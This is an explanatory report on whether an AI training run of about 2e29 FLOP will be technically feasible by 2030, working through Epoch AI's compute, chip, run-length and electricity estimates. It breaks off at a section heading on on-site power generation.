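# Whether an AI training run of about 2e29 FLOP will be technically feasible by 2030

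## The claim and the arithmetic behind it

Developers train an AI model such as GPT-4 by having thousands of specialised chips do simple arithmetic for weeks or months. The amount of arithmetic used to train the largest models, called "compute", has grown four- or fivefold a year since about 2010. Whether that growth can continue depends partly on electricity supply, chip manufacturing, the cables that connect the chips, and the data available for training. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 20 August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues concluded that by 2030 a developer would likely be able to train a single model with about 2e29 operations. That is a 2 followed by 29 zeros, or roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4.

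### The units

FLOP is short for floating-point operations. Daniel Filan, introducing an interview with Sevilla on the podcast AXRP (2024), explained a FLOP as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and the speed of a chip or cluster of chips is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what output it gives for a given input. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. The data arrives as tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than a word (developers can also turn pictures, video and sound into tokens). A training run is the computation that produces one model. The chips pass a batch of tokens through the model, measure how far its predictions fall from the real data, shift all the parameters slightly so as to reduce the error, and start again with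 the next batch. Each token costs about two FLOP per parameter on the way forward, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more on the way back, when the chips work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters. The largest training datasets Epoch knew of in 2024 held around 15 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 3.6e25 FLOP, close to the 4e25 Epoch gives for the Llama run.

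The formula doesn't determine how to split a given amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. Epoch uses the "Chinchilla" rule, a 2022 finding by DeepMind researchers that a dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token) learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. Compute then equals 120 times the square of the parameter count, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, but only 100 times the parameters and 100 times the data of a model that followed the rule at GPT-4's compute.

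OpenAI trained GPT-2, which could write rudimentary text, with about 2e21 FLOP in 2019, and GPT-4 with about 2e25 FLOP in 2023. These are outside estimates, because leading developers rarely publish how much compute their models used. Most such estimates come from Epoch's public database, which covers more than 3,700 models according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. Training runs have grown since the 2024 report. The first model Epoch estimates at above 1e26 FLOP is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. The largest run in Epoch's records as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP. A 2e29 FLOP run would use about 400 times as much compute as Grok 4.

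A run of 2e29 FLOP is equivalent to 10,000 GPT-4 training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 the largest single site could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. At that rate, the site would need about 40 years to complete a 2e29 FLOP run.

All these figures cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments that come before it. Total development compute can be much larger. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. The upward trend describes the largest runs in the industry, and a developer's newest model can use less training compute than its previous one, as GPT-5 did.

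### Where 2e29 comes from

Epoch got the number by extending a trend. The largest training runs in mid-2024 were of the order of 5e25 FLOP, the historical growth rate was about 4x a year, and there were six years to go:

5e25 × 4⁶ ≈ 2e29

In a footnote to the same report, Epoch calculates the figure slightly differently, starting from 3.8e25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 and applying growth of 4.1x a year. The result is 1.8e29, which also rounds to 2e29. Epoch therefore got 2e29 by extending the historical trend to 2030, and only then asked whether anything would prevent a training run of that size. The figure was also attractive as a target because a 2030 model trained with that much compute would exceed GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

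Because growth compounds over six years, the result is very sensitive to the growth rate. The same starting point leads to 3.6e28 FLOP at 3x a year and 7.8e29 at 5x. Epoch AI's later estimates vary within that range. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, while *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, uses 4x to 5x and estimates about 1e29 FLOP for the largest models of 2030. A factor of two in either direction is well within the uncertainty, so the claim is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

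Even 4x a year is unusually fast. The 2024 report compares it with the peak growth of mobile phone adoption (2x a year, 1980 to 1987), solar power installation (1.5x, 2001 to 2010) and human genome sequencing (3.3x, 2008 to 2015). Expecting a faster trend than any of these to last another six years requires an argument, which the body of the report provides. Sevilla and colleagues identified four possible shortages and estimated the largest training run that each, on its own, would permit in 2030. They entered the uncertain quantities as ranges and carried those through the calculation, so each limit is also a range.

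| Limit | What might run short | Largest run possible in 2030 (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for AI data centers in the United States | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | Factory capacity for AI chips | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Data | Text, images and video to train on | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | Time, because some steps of training must follow one another | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

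An 80% interval leaves roughly a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies below its lower end. That lower end is a tenth of the 2e29 FLOP target for power, less than a third for data, half for chips, and fifteen times the target for latency. Epoch's estimates therefore leave a real possibility that power, data or chips would prevent the run, and for power that chance is well above one in ten. Epoch expected power to be the first limit reached and chips the second. The "likely" in its conclusion should be read literally, especially because a run has to get past all four limits at once.

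The table leaves out cost. Epoch estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and thought it at least plausible that someone would pay, but treated a proper analysis of that decision as out of scope.

### From operations to chips

To compare 2e29 FLOP with anything a company can buy or build, one more formula is needed:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

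Peak speed is the manufacturer's rated maximum, and it depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes each number less exact but lets the chip do more operations per second. The Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip when Epoch wrote, has a peak speed of about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and about 2e15 at 8-bit. Meta trained Llama 3.1 at 16 bits. Epoch assumed that developers would switch to 8 bits by 2030. It excluded 4-bit training, which researchers had demonstrated but might not prove useful in practice.

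Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful training work. It is always well below 100 percent, usually 30 to 40 percent, because chips wait for data from memory or from one another, and because hardware fails. For the Llama run, Meta used 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At full 16-bit speed, the chips would have done 1e26 FLOP in that time. The run took 4e25 FLOP, so utilisation was about 40 percent, which Epoch also assumed for 2030.

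For the 2030 run, then, a single H100 at 8-bit precision and 40 percent utilisation does 8e14 useful FLOP every second, and about 1.26e22 in six months. Dividing 2e29 by that number gives:

2e29 ÷ (2e15 × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds) ≈ 16 million chips

Epoch's main text gives "almost 20M" chips for the same run, and the report gives 30 million elsewhere. Its footnoted calculation supports 16 million chips for a six-month run, while the 30 million figure is for a three-month run.

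The length of the run matters as much as any other term. A nine-month run, the longest Epoch considered, would need about 10.5 million H100s. A 100-day run, roughly what outsiders believe GPT-4 took, would need 29 million. Epoch expected runs to lengthen, in line with a trend of about 20 percent a year since 2010. Its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, instead cites reports that frontier training had settled at around two months. It suggests that durations may stay flat because a run that lasts too long misses out on better algorithms and chips. A two-month run would need about 48 million H100s, three times the six-month figure. The other assumptions have smaller effects. Lowering utilisation to 30 percent raises the six-month requirement to 21 million, and staying at 16-bit precision doubles it to 32 million.

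Such a cluster would use newer chips than the H100, which a newer generation was already replacing in 2024. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for adding up the capacity of chips of different makes and ages. One H100e equals one H100 at its peak 8-bit speed of about 2e15 FLOP/s. Epoch expected the performance of a leading chip to rise about eightfold by 2030. On that assumption, 16 million H100e would be about 2 million physical chips, roughly the number of H100s that forecasters expected Nvidia to ship in 2024.

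The conversion to H100e can depend on arithmetic precision. Epoch's 2024 report gives the example of a planned Amazon cluster of 100,000 Trainium2 chips with a total speed of 65e18 FLOP/s. The cluster equals about 66,000 H100s if that speed refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and about 33,000 if it refers to 8-bit. H100e counts from different sources can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

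As of November 2026, the largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch puts at 1.5 million H100e. At 8 bits and 40 percent utilisation, that is a little under a tenth of what a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP requires, and Colossus 2 alone would need more than five years to finish it. But the largest known data center in September 2024 had about 100,000 H100e, and Epoch finds that the record has doubled every seven months since.

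### Who has relied on the figure

The claim first appeared on a research group's website, and documents with much more institutional weight have since repeated it. These documents mostly cite the claim rather than check it, though readers could easily get the impression that several bodies have verified it.

The clearest case is Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). The plan assumes that AI will continue to be developed by present methods, and defends this assumption partly by arguing that compute can plausibly keep growing at its recent rate for five more years. To support this argument, it reviews the four limits in Epoch's 2024 report, which it describes as the most detailed study of the topic to date, but it offers no estimate of its own.

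Shah and colleagues also omit some of the uncertainty in Epoch's report. They write that Epoch found power "will not limit scaling" on the current path, but Epoch named power as the constraint most likely to limit scaling first. They also pair Epoch's projection of 100 million H100e for training with a run of 2e29 FLOP, although in Epoch's report that many chips would support 9e29 FLOP. Like Epoch, they note that technical feasibility is no evidence that developers will be willing to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

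Over 100 experts helped to prepare the International AI Safety Report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for it. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also state that exponential growth in compute is technically feasible until around 2030. They calculate that at 5x a year, the largest models could then use about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. Since the largest runs already exceed 1e26 FLOP, that implies roughly 3e29 FLOP, which is close to Epoch's target. For the growth rate and the absence of fundamental bottlenecks in chips and energy, they cite only Epoch's work, namely a page of trends, an article on growth rates and the 2024 report. Epoch researcher Anson Ho was also a member of the writing group.

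Epoch returned to the question in *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, though the conclusions are Epoch's own. The report again finds the technical obstacles surmountable until 2030 and names investment as the largest uncertainty. This is useful but isn't independent confirmation, because Epoch is revisiting its own finding. Epoch's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* reaches a similar number by starting from a budget. If the United States spent $244 billion a year for three years, matching the Apollo program's peak share of national income, it could buy enough chips for a 100-day run of about 1.2e29 FLOP. That calculation doesn't extrapolate from the growth of past training runs, but it assumes the money could be turned into working chips.

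The International AI Safety Report is less certain on this point than its statement about feasibility suggests. It lists whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace with AI development as a gap in the evidence. It also includes four scenarios for 2030, drawn up with the OECD, two of which cite Epoch's 2024 report. In one of these two, progress continues because compute meets no substantial limit before 2030. In the other, progress slows, partly because of shortages of hardware, data and energy.

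## What "technically feasible by 2030" means

A training run of 2e29 FLOP could be feasible in at least four senses:

1. Physics and engineering allow it. Enough chips could work together on one model and finish in a reasonable time.
2. The chips, and the electricity to run them, will exist by then.
3. One developer could assemble enough of both.
4. Someone will do it.

In its 2024 report, Epoch AI asserted all of these except the last. Its latency limit concerns engineering, and its power and chip limits are projections of supply. To estimate one developer's share of that supply, Epoch assumed that a single company could put only about 10 to 40 percent of the available chips or power into one run. It did not forecast whether any company would choose to do the run. In one sentence, Epoch also called the run "very likely" possible, a stronger claim than its intervals support.

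Supply is hard to separate fully from willingness to spend. Utilities and chip factories expand when they expect customers, and Epoch took its growth rates largely from their plans and forecasts, which already assume some level of spending by AI companies. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a scenario in which AI progress disappoints investors and the largest cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion, compared with $200 billion if past trends continue. If investors are disappointed, many of the chips for a 2e29 FLOP run might never be made, even though making them was technically possible. The second statement is therefore that the chips and power will exist if demand for AI computing keeps growing roughly as suppliers expect. The third statement covers whether a developer can raise the money, and the fourth covers whether it decides to spend it.

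### The deadline

"By 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. Epoch's 2024 report uses the phrase interchangeably with "by the end of this decade", and calculates six years of growth from mid-2024, which ends in mid-2030. The choice matters because, at 4x growth a year, the trend gives 1e29 FLOP at the start of 2030 and 4e29 at the end.

"Able to train a model by the end of the decade" most naturally means that the training run finishes, not just starts, by 31 December 2030, even if the developer releases the model months later. A six-month run would then need its cluster by the beginning of July 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so construction would have to start by about May 2028. These dates could slip slightly, because a developer can add chips to a run already under way.

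A shorter run would not help much. A two-month run could start four months later, at the end of October 2030, but it would need 48 million H100e instead of 16 million, three times as many. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, so it would rise only about 36 percent in those four months.

### How long a run may last

A longer run needs fewer chips, but Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued in *The longest training run* that training for years on a modest cluster would be a mistake, because a competitor who started later with better chips and algorithms would overtake the developer.

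Their simplest case is a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. A run that starts L years before the deadline then performs an amount of compute proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

A longer run increases the first factor but reduces the second, because its chips are older. The product is largest when L = 1/g. With the 2022 estimate of g = 0.281, the optimal length is about 3.6 years, which is no real constraint.

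Algorithms make the limit much tighter. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, and a developer largely commits to a method at the start. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is therefore added to g. In a later analysis, Epoch AI used 3x a year for algorithms and 1.35x for hardware:

L = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Its interval, which allows for uncertainty in both rates, is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Growing budgets are another reason to wait, and in the 2022 calculation they shortened the best run to 6.5 months. This effect is weaker if the developer can spend new money on extra chips during the run. Sevilla and colleagues added that case in May 2026 and, using their original growth rates, got 10.2 months.

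Epoch found that training time for the largest language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, further growth has to come from more or better chips. To keep training compute growing at 4x a year, the computing power devoted to a run would then have to grow 4x a year, rather than the 2.9x needed while runs lengthen by 1.4x. If frontier runs have already settled at around two months, as Epoch suggested in *AI in 2030*, compute growth already depends entirely on more or better chips.

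The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number in the calculation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3x a year, but from the falling price of using open models, which is not quite the same as training efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. In the formula above, 10x a year shortens the best run to 4.6 months, while 2x gives 12 months and 50x gives just under 3. But the same essay attributes much of this progress to better training data, which a developer can often introduce partway through a run, so the formula probably exaggerates the disadvantage of starting early.

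There is also evidence that developers do not plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a 2023 student project mentored by Epoch researchers, examined 95 past runs. The chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which would be surprising if developers timed their runs to get the best hardware. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a delay of a few months usually brings no improvement. The calculation also counts the chips' whole cost against a single run, although they are still useful afterwards. Correcting for this favours even shorter runs, because a developer able to rent any number of chips for any period would wait until the last moment and rent a huge number.

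The longest run in the students' data lasted six months. The students were more than 95 percent confident that the theory was wrong about how developers had chosen run lengths, but they still found most of its upper limits plausible. An Epoch researcher replied that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late, and that a limit of about a year should still hold. The students' evidence is a good reason to doubt the theory's explanation of run lengths, but a much weaker reason to expect runs longer than a year.

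A more important limitation of the theory here is that the 8.6-month figure maximises what a developer gets out of its compute after allowing for better algorithms, whereas 2e29 FLOP is a plain count of operations. If only the count matters, better algorithms drop out of the formula and the best run length returns to more than three years. The 8.6-month limit therefore describes what a sensible developer would choose, although a cluster could physically run for longer.

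### What counts as one run

The definition needs a limit on run length, because otherwise a longer run could make up for almost any shortage of chips and the claim would be too easy to satisfy. An 18-month run, for example, would need only 5.3 million H100e, and nothing technical rules it out. But it would have to start by mid-2029, and a competitor starting a year later could use algorithms about three times as efficient. This report therefore excludes 18-month runs. A sensible maximum is nine months, which is the longest run Epoch assumed in 2024 and is close to its later estimate of the limit.

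Runs in 4-bit arithmetic count, although Epoch left them out of its projections. Epoch already treated 8-bit and 16-bit operations as equal, so excluding 4-bit operations would be inconsistent. The European Commission (2025) also counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. If a chip did twice as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8, the six-month run would need 8 million H100e instead of 16 million, so estimates based on 8-bit arithmetic are cautious in this respect.

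A harder case is a run in which most of the operations generate data. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the successful ones. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which is a third of the computation needed to train on it. If a developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, generation takes about 77 percent of the operations. The share can be far higher, as with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, where DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much compute on simulated games as on training the underlying model.

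The rules in force count most of this work. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and all 100 count. The Commission leaves out failed experiments, evaluations, and the training of separate models that only grade outputs. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Epoch's database likewise treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, since the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further.

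Compute used to produce attempts and generated data counts if the developer produces them for this model within the nine months, whether it keeps or discards them. This matters because AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that leading developers will move compute from initial training towards later training and synthetic data. Counting this compute also makes the target easier to reach than the one Epoch analysed. Epoch's data and latency limits assume that the whole 2e29 FLOP goes into ordinary training, whereas a run made up mostly of generation needs less outside data and less synchronisation between chips.

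If a developer trains ten models with 2e28 FLOP each and then averages their parameters into one, that should count here as ten runs of 2e28 FLOP, not one run of 2e29. The European Commission's guidelines would add up the compute and count 2e29 FLOP for the merged model, which makes sense for a regulator who wants to know what went into it. But each of the ten runs could take place at a different site without exchanging any data with the others. Under the Chinchilla rule, each model, and therefore their average, would have about 13 trillion parameters, compared with 41 trillion for a single run of the full size. If the sites instead combine their results repeatedly during training and each continues from the combined version, they are all working on the same model, and it counts as one run.

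A government could also carry out the run. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, Epoch AI estimated that a US national project could do so by the end of 2027 if it brought most of the country's AI chips under one organisation. The project would have about 27 million H100e and draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Epoch estimates that a 100-day run would reach around 3e29 FLOP. At 8 bits and 40 percent utilisation, the total would be closer to 1.9e29, which is still enough. The estimate assumes political support and ample funding, and Epoch notes that the trial runs needed before such a large increase in scale would take time.

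A run by a government that pays for its chips counts, because that government is a developer like any other, but a run that relies on taking over other companies' chips does not. Epoch estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute. A government that could order companies to pool their chips would also not have to compete for them, and the 2024 claim assumes that developers do.

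A legal ban on the run would affect whether anyone does it, but not whether it is technically feasible. Permit rules that delay power lines do affect feasibility because they reduce the electricity available, so they belong in the estimate of supply. A run of 2e29 FLOP would exceed the EU's compute threshold of 1e25 FLOP by a factor of 20,000 and California's threshold of 1e26 by a factor of 2,000, but neither threshold prohibits training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model passes the EU threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting.

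From here on, "technically feasible by 2030" means that at least one developer could, if it chose to, train a single model with about 2e29 FLOP in a run that lasts no more than nine months and ends by 31 December 2030. The developer has to obtain the chips, power and money in competition with others. The standard case is a six-month run at 8-bit precision, which needs 16 million H100e by mid-2030.

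## Whether there will be enough electricity

In 2024, Epoch expected power to be the first limit developers would reach. It estimated how much power a 2e29 FLOP run would need in 2030 by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 run, and compared that with how much a single developer could plausibly obtain in the United States.

### How Epoch arrived at 6 gigawatts

An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server, the network, cooling and power distribution bring the total to about 1,700 watts per chip, so Meta's 16,000 H100s needed 27 megawatts (MW). A 2e29 FLOP run is 5,000 times as large as Llama's. With the same chips and the same schedule, it would need about 136 gigawatts (GW), more than a tenth of all US generating capacity. Epoch AI expected three changes to bring this down:

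- Chips would do about 4 times as much work per watt by 2030, if efficiency kept improving by 28 percent a year as it had since 2010.
- Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double the work per watt again.
- Runs would last 3 times as long, which spreads the same work over more days.

Together, these reduce the power requirement by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

A run three times as long as the Llama run would last 216 days, or about seven months. The same method gives 20 GW for a two-month run, 6.7 GW for the standard six-month run and 4.5 GW for a nine-month run. For comparison, New York City's demand peaks at 11 GW, and a large aluminium smelter in Bahrain uses 1.6 GW.

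### What existing hardware implies

Data on Colossus 2, unavailable in 2024, provide a check on this estimate. Epoch AI puts the site at 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power (power for the computing equipment alone), or 845 watts per H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page gives almost the same ratio as of June 2026, with 946 MW for 1.11 million H100e. At 845 watts each, 16 million H100e would need 13.5 GW. Cooling and other overheads add about 30 percent across the 99 sites that Epoch tracks, which brings the total to 17.6 GW.

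Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, and a developer in 2030 would have better ones. Efficiency would have to improve by about 27 percent a year to cut the power requirement from 17.6 GW to 6.7 GW by mid-2030. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the US Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch, gives historical rates of 26 percent a year for a broad set of AI chips and 40 percent for the most widely used ones. The B200 came out two years after the H100 and does 62 percent more work per watt, which is also an improvement of about 27 percent a year. Epoch's 2024 figure still looks attainable, but it leaves little room for a slowdown and assumes that all the cluster's chips are new.

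In practice, a developer would use some older chips too. If its fleet grew 2.5x a year, in line with chip sales, about 60 percent of its computing power would be less than a year old. The table gives the total power, including overheads, that 16 million H100e would need in mid-2030 for different rates of improvement and ages of hardware.

| Efficiency gain per year | All hardware new in mid-2030 | Hardware one year old on average | Hardware two years old on average |
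|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 7.0 GW | 8.8 GW | 11.1 GW |
| 33% | 5.6 GW | 7.5 GW | 9.9 GW |
| 40% | 4.6 GW | 6.4 GW | 9.0 GW |

The one-year column is the most realistic for a fast-growing developer, and 8 GW is a reasonable working figure. The choice of chip could change that figure considerably. The New Carlisle site, which uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, needs about 1,270 watts of IT power per H100e, 50% more than Colossus 2. Training at 4 bits would roughly halve the power requirement if it doubled the chips' speed without raising their power draw.

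### Why 10 GW can yield only 5e28 FLOP

In October 2025, Epoch published an example that seems to contradict its earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW cluster that completes a run of only 5e28 FLOP, a quarter of the target. The cluster has 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with a combined speed of 2e22 FLOP/s, and runs for 100 days at 30 percent utilisation:

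2e22 × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.2e28 FLOP

The 2024 estimate assumed a run of 216 days, which gives 2.16 times as much compute, and 40 percent utilisation, which gives another 1.33 times. It also assumed 2030 chips that would need 425 watts per H100e, including overheads. The GB200 cluster needs about 1,000 watts per H100e, so better chips add a further factor of 2.35. With all three changes, the 10 GW cluster would complete 3.5e29 FLOP, and a run of 2e29 FLOP would need slightly less than 6 GW, which agrees with the 2024 estimate.

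The power needed depends heavily on the length of the run, the utilisation rate and the choice of chip. A 100-day run on GB200 chips at 30 percent utilisation would need nearly 40 GW to reach 2e29 FLOP.

### Growth in training runs and single sites

The largest training runs already need far more power than they did a few years ago. According to EPRI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, while xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at a site with a peak capacity of about 150 MW. From 2018 to 2025, the power needed for the largest runs grew about 2.2x a year. To forecast the next few years, EPRI and Epoch split that growth into its causes:

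power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × growth in run length)

EPRI and Epoch assumed that compute would grow 4.2x a year, efficiency by 33 to 52 percent a year and run length by 10 to 20 percent a year. Under these assumptions, power for the largest run grows 2.2x to 2.9x a year and reaches 4 to 16 GW by 2030. The range extends well above 6 GW partly because they expected run lengths to grow more slowly than before.

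A run that needs 8 GW in mid-2030 is well within this forecast. Power would have to grow 2.2x a year from Grok 4's 150 MW in 2025, which matches the historical rate. But the forecast only covers how much power developers would want. EPRI did not model whether the power industry could deliver it, and considered it unclear whether even a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030. Epoch produced the projections, so they aren't independent support for its 2024 estimate.

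The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. If that trend continued from Colossus 2, a site would reach about 6 GW of IT power, equivalent to an 8 GW facility, in late 2028. The projects now under construction are smaller. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch expects to reach 2.26 GW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would imply about 4.3 GW.

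Epoch's ranking includes only sites where construction has started, and developers can now build the largest sites in under two years. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had 946 MW of IT power there 16 months later. The biggest sites of mid-2030 may therefore not appear in satellite images until 2028. One candidate is a data center in Wyoming, planned for 1.8 GW at first. Its developer, Crusoe, says it designed the site to expand to 10 GW.

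A developer is more likely to reach 8 GW by combining several sites, provided they can exchange data fast enough to train one model. OpenAI's Stargate project is the best example. In April 2026, Epoch AI projected that Stargate's US sites would exceed 9 GW by 2029 (*AI energy use*). At the time, only 0.3 GW was running, at Abilene in Texas, and six more sites were under construction. By November, Abilene alone had 0.824 GW of IT power. If OpenAI finishes on schedule, it will have enough power for the run about a year before it needs it, but it would have to take most of that capacity away from serving users and other research.

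### How much power one developer could obtain

In 2024, Epoch estimated that a single data center campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030, enough for a training run of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. It based the range on deals and plans at the time, from Amazon's contract for 960 MW of nuclear power in Pennsylvania to a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering.

For a run spread over several sites, Epoch started with the whole US data center industry. It put total capacity at about 40 GW in 2024 and considered growth of 10 to 30 percent a year achievable. At a central rate of 15 percent, capacity would reach 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage would take about 60 GW of that, if their demand grew 8 percent a year, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch then assumed that the leading company would control a third of AI capacity and could use 80 percent of its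 share for one run:

30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

That was more than the 6 GW requirement, but not by much. Because Epoch calculated AI's share as whatever other uses left over, a small change in total growth has a large effect on it. At 10 percent growth, about 12 GW would remain for AI and 3 GW for the run, compared with about 60 GW and 16 GW at 20 percent. This sensitivity helps explain why Epoch's final range was so wide, at 2 to 45 GW. Epoch based its power limit of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP on that range.

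AI capacity has since grown much faster than Epoch assumed. Epoch's central estimate was that US AI capacity would grow 47 percent a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which implies 6.5 GW two years later. Epoch now estimates that the world had about 30 GW by the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the share EPRI assumes, the country had around 15 GW, more than twice as much as expected. Part of the gap exists because the 3 GW excluded cooling. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts 20 to 30 GW of US demand by late 2027, so demand could reach the 30 GW forecast for 2030 more than two years early.

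EPRI considers more than 50 GW of US AI capacity plausible in 2030. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) says demand could reach 100 GW if the trend continues. An 8 GW run would take 16 percent of the lower figure or 8 percent of the higher one, compared with the 26 percent Epoch thought one run could get. The power estimate therefore leaves more room than it did in 2024, as long as the industry can build and connect 50 GW.

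### Waiting for the grid

Many people doubt that there will be enough electricity. The think tank CSIS starts its paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* from the premise that electricity is the most binding constraint on American computing capacity. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has said that the company would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch disagreed in December 2025, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Much of the disagreement is about timing. The United States could certainly generate another 50 GW eventually, but a six-month run has to start by July 2030 to finish that year.

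Connecting a large data center to the grid is slow because the utility or regional grid operator must first study whether its lines and power plants can handle the extra demand. Epoch's article on decentralized training reports that requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months. At that pace, a developer that applied in December 2026 would wait until at least July 2031 for an answer.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, tried to speed this up in 2026. In June, it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large customers or propose new ones. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose solutions if the operators didn't act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*, 2026). All six have filed proposals, according to *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*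 (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The proposals differ on costs, on when the operator may cut a customer's supply, and on whether a project must bring its own power.

PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, wants to study new data centers and new power plants together in a 12-month process. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. Results would arrive around the end of 2028, about 18 months before a six-month run has to begin. That is enough time if the developer builds the data center during the study and needs no major new power lines, but one delay could make the data center late. For the 2030 run, developers will mostly have to use sites with applications already filed, or sites that don't need to go through the queue.

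Connecting new power plants has become faster. In 2024, Epoch cited an average wait of five years. In October 2026, FERC official Deepak Ramlatchan put the best case at 375 days and the worst at roughly two years or more, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026).

PJM still does not have enough power plants. It holds auctions to pay owners to have plants available in future years, and the latest one, for 2028/29, fell 6.8 GW short of the reserve PJM wants. The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026) describes PJM's plan to buy the missing capacity separately. The new plants would not have to be running until June 2032, two years too late for a training run in 2030. FERC accepted the plan in September but suspended it for five months, mainly because of a dispute over who should pay.

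New transmission lines take even longer, typically about 10 years, so any line that will be ready by 2030 must already be well under way. The highest-capacity US power corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. An 8 GW campus would need more than one of them unless it had power plants nearby, which is another reason to spread the run over several sites. Epoch's 10 GW example uses 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. The largest, in Maryland, runs only when demand peaks, so it generates only about 2 percent of what it could in a year. Epoch used these plants to show how much capacity sits idle on the grid, and acknowledges that they might not be available.

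### Generating power on site

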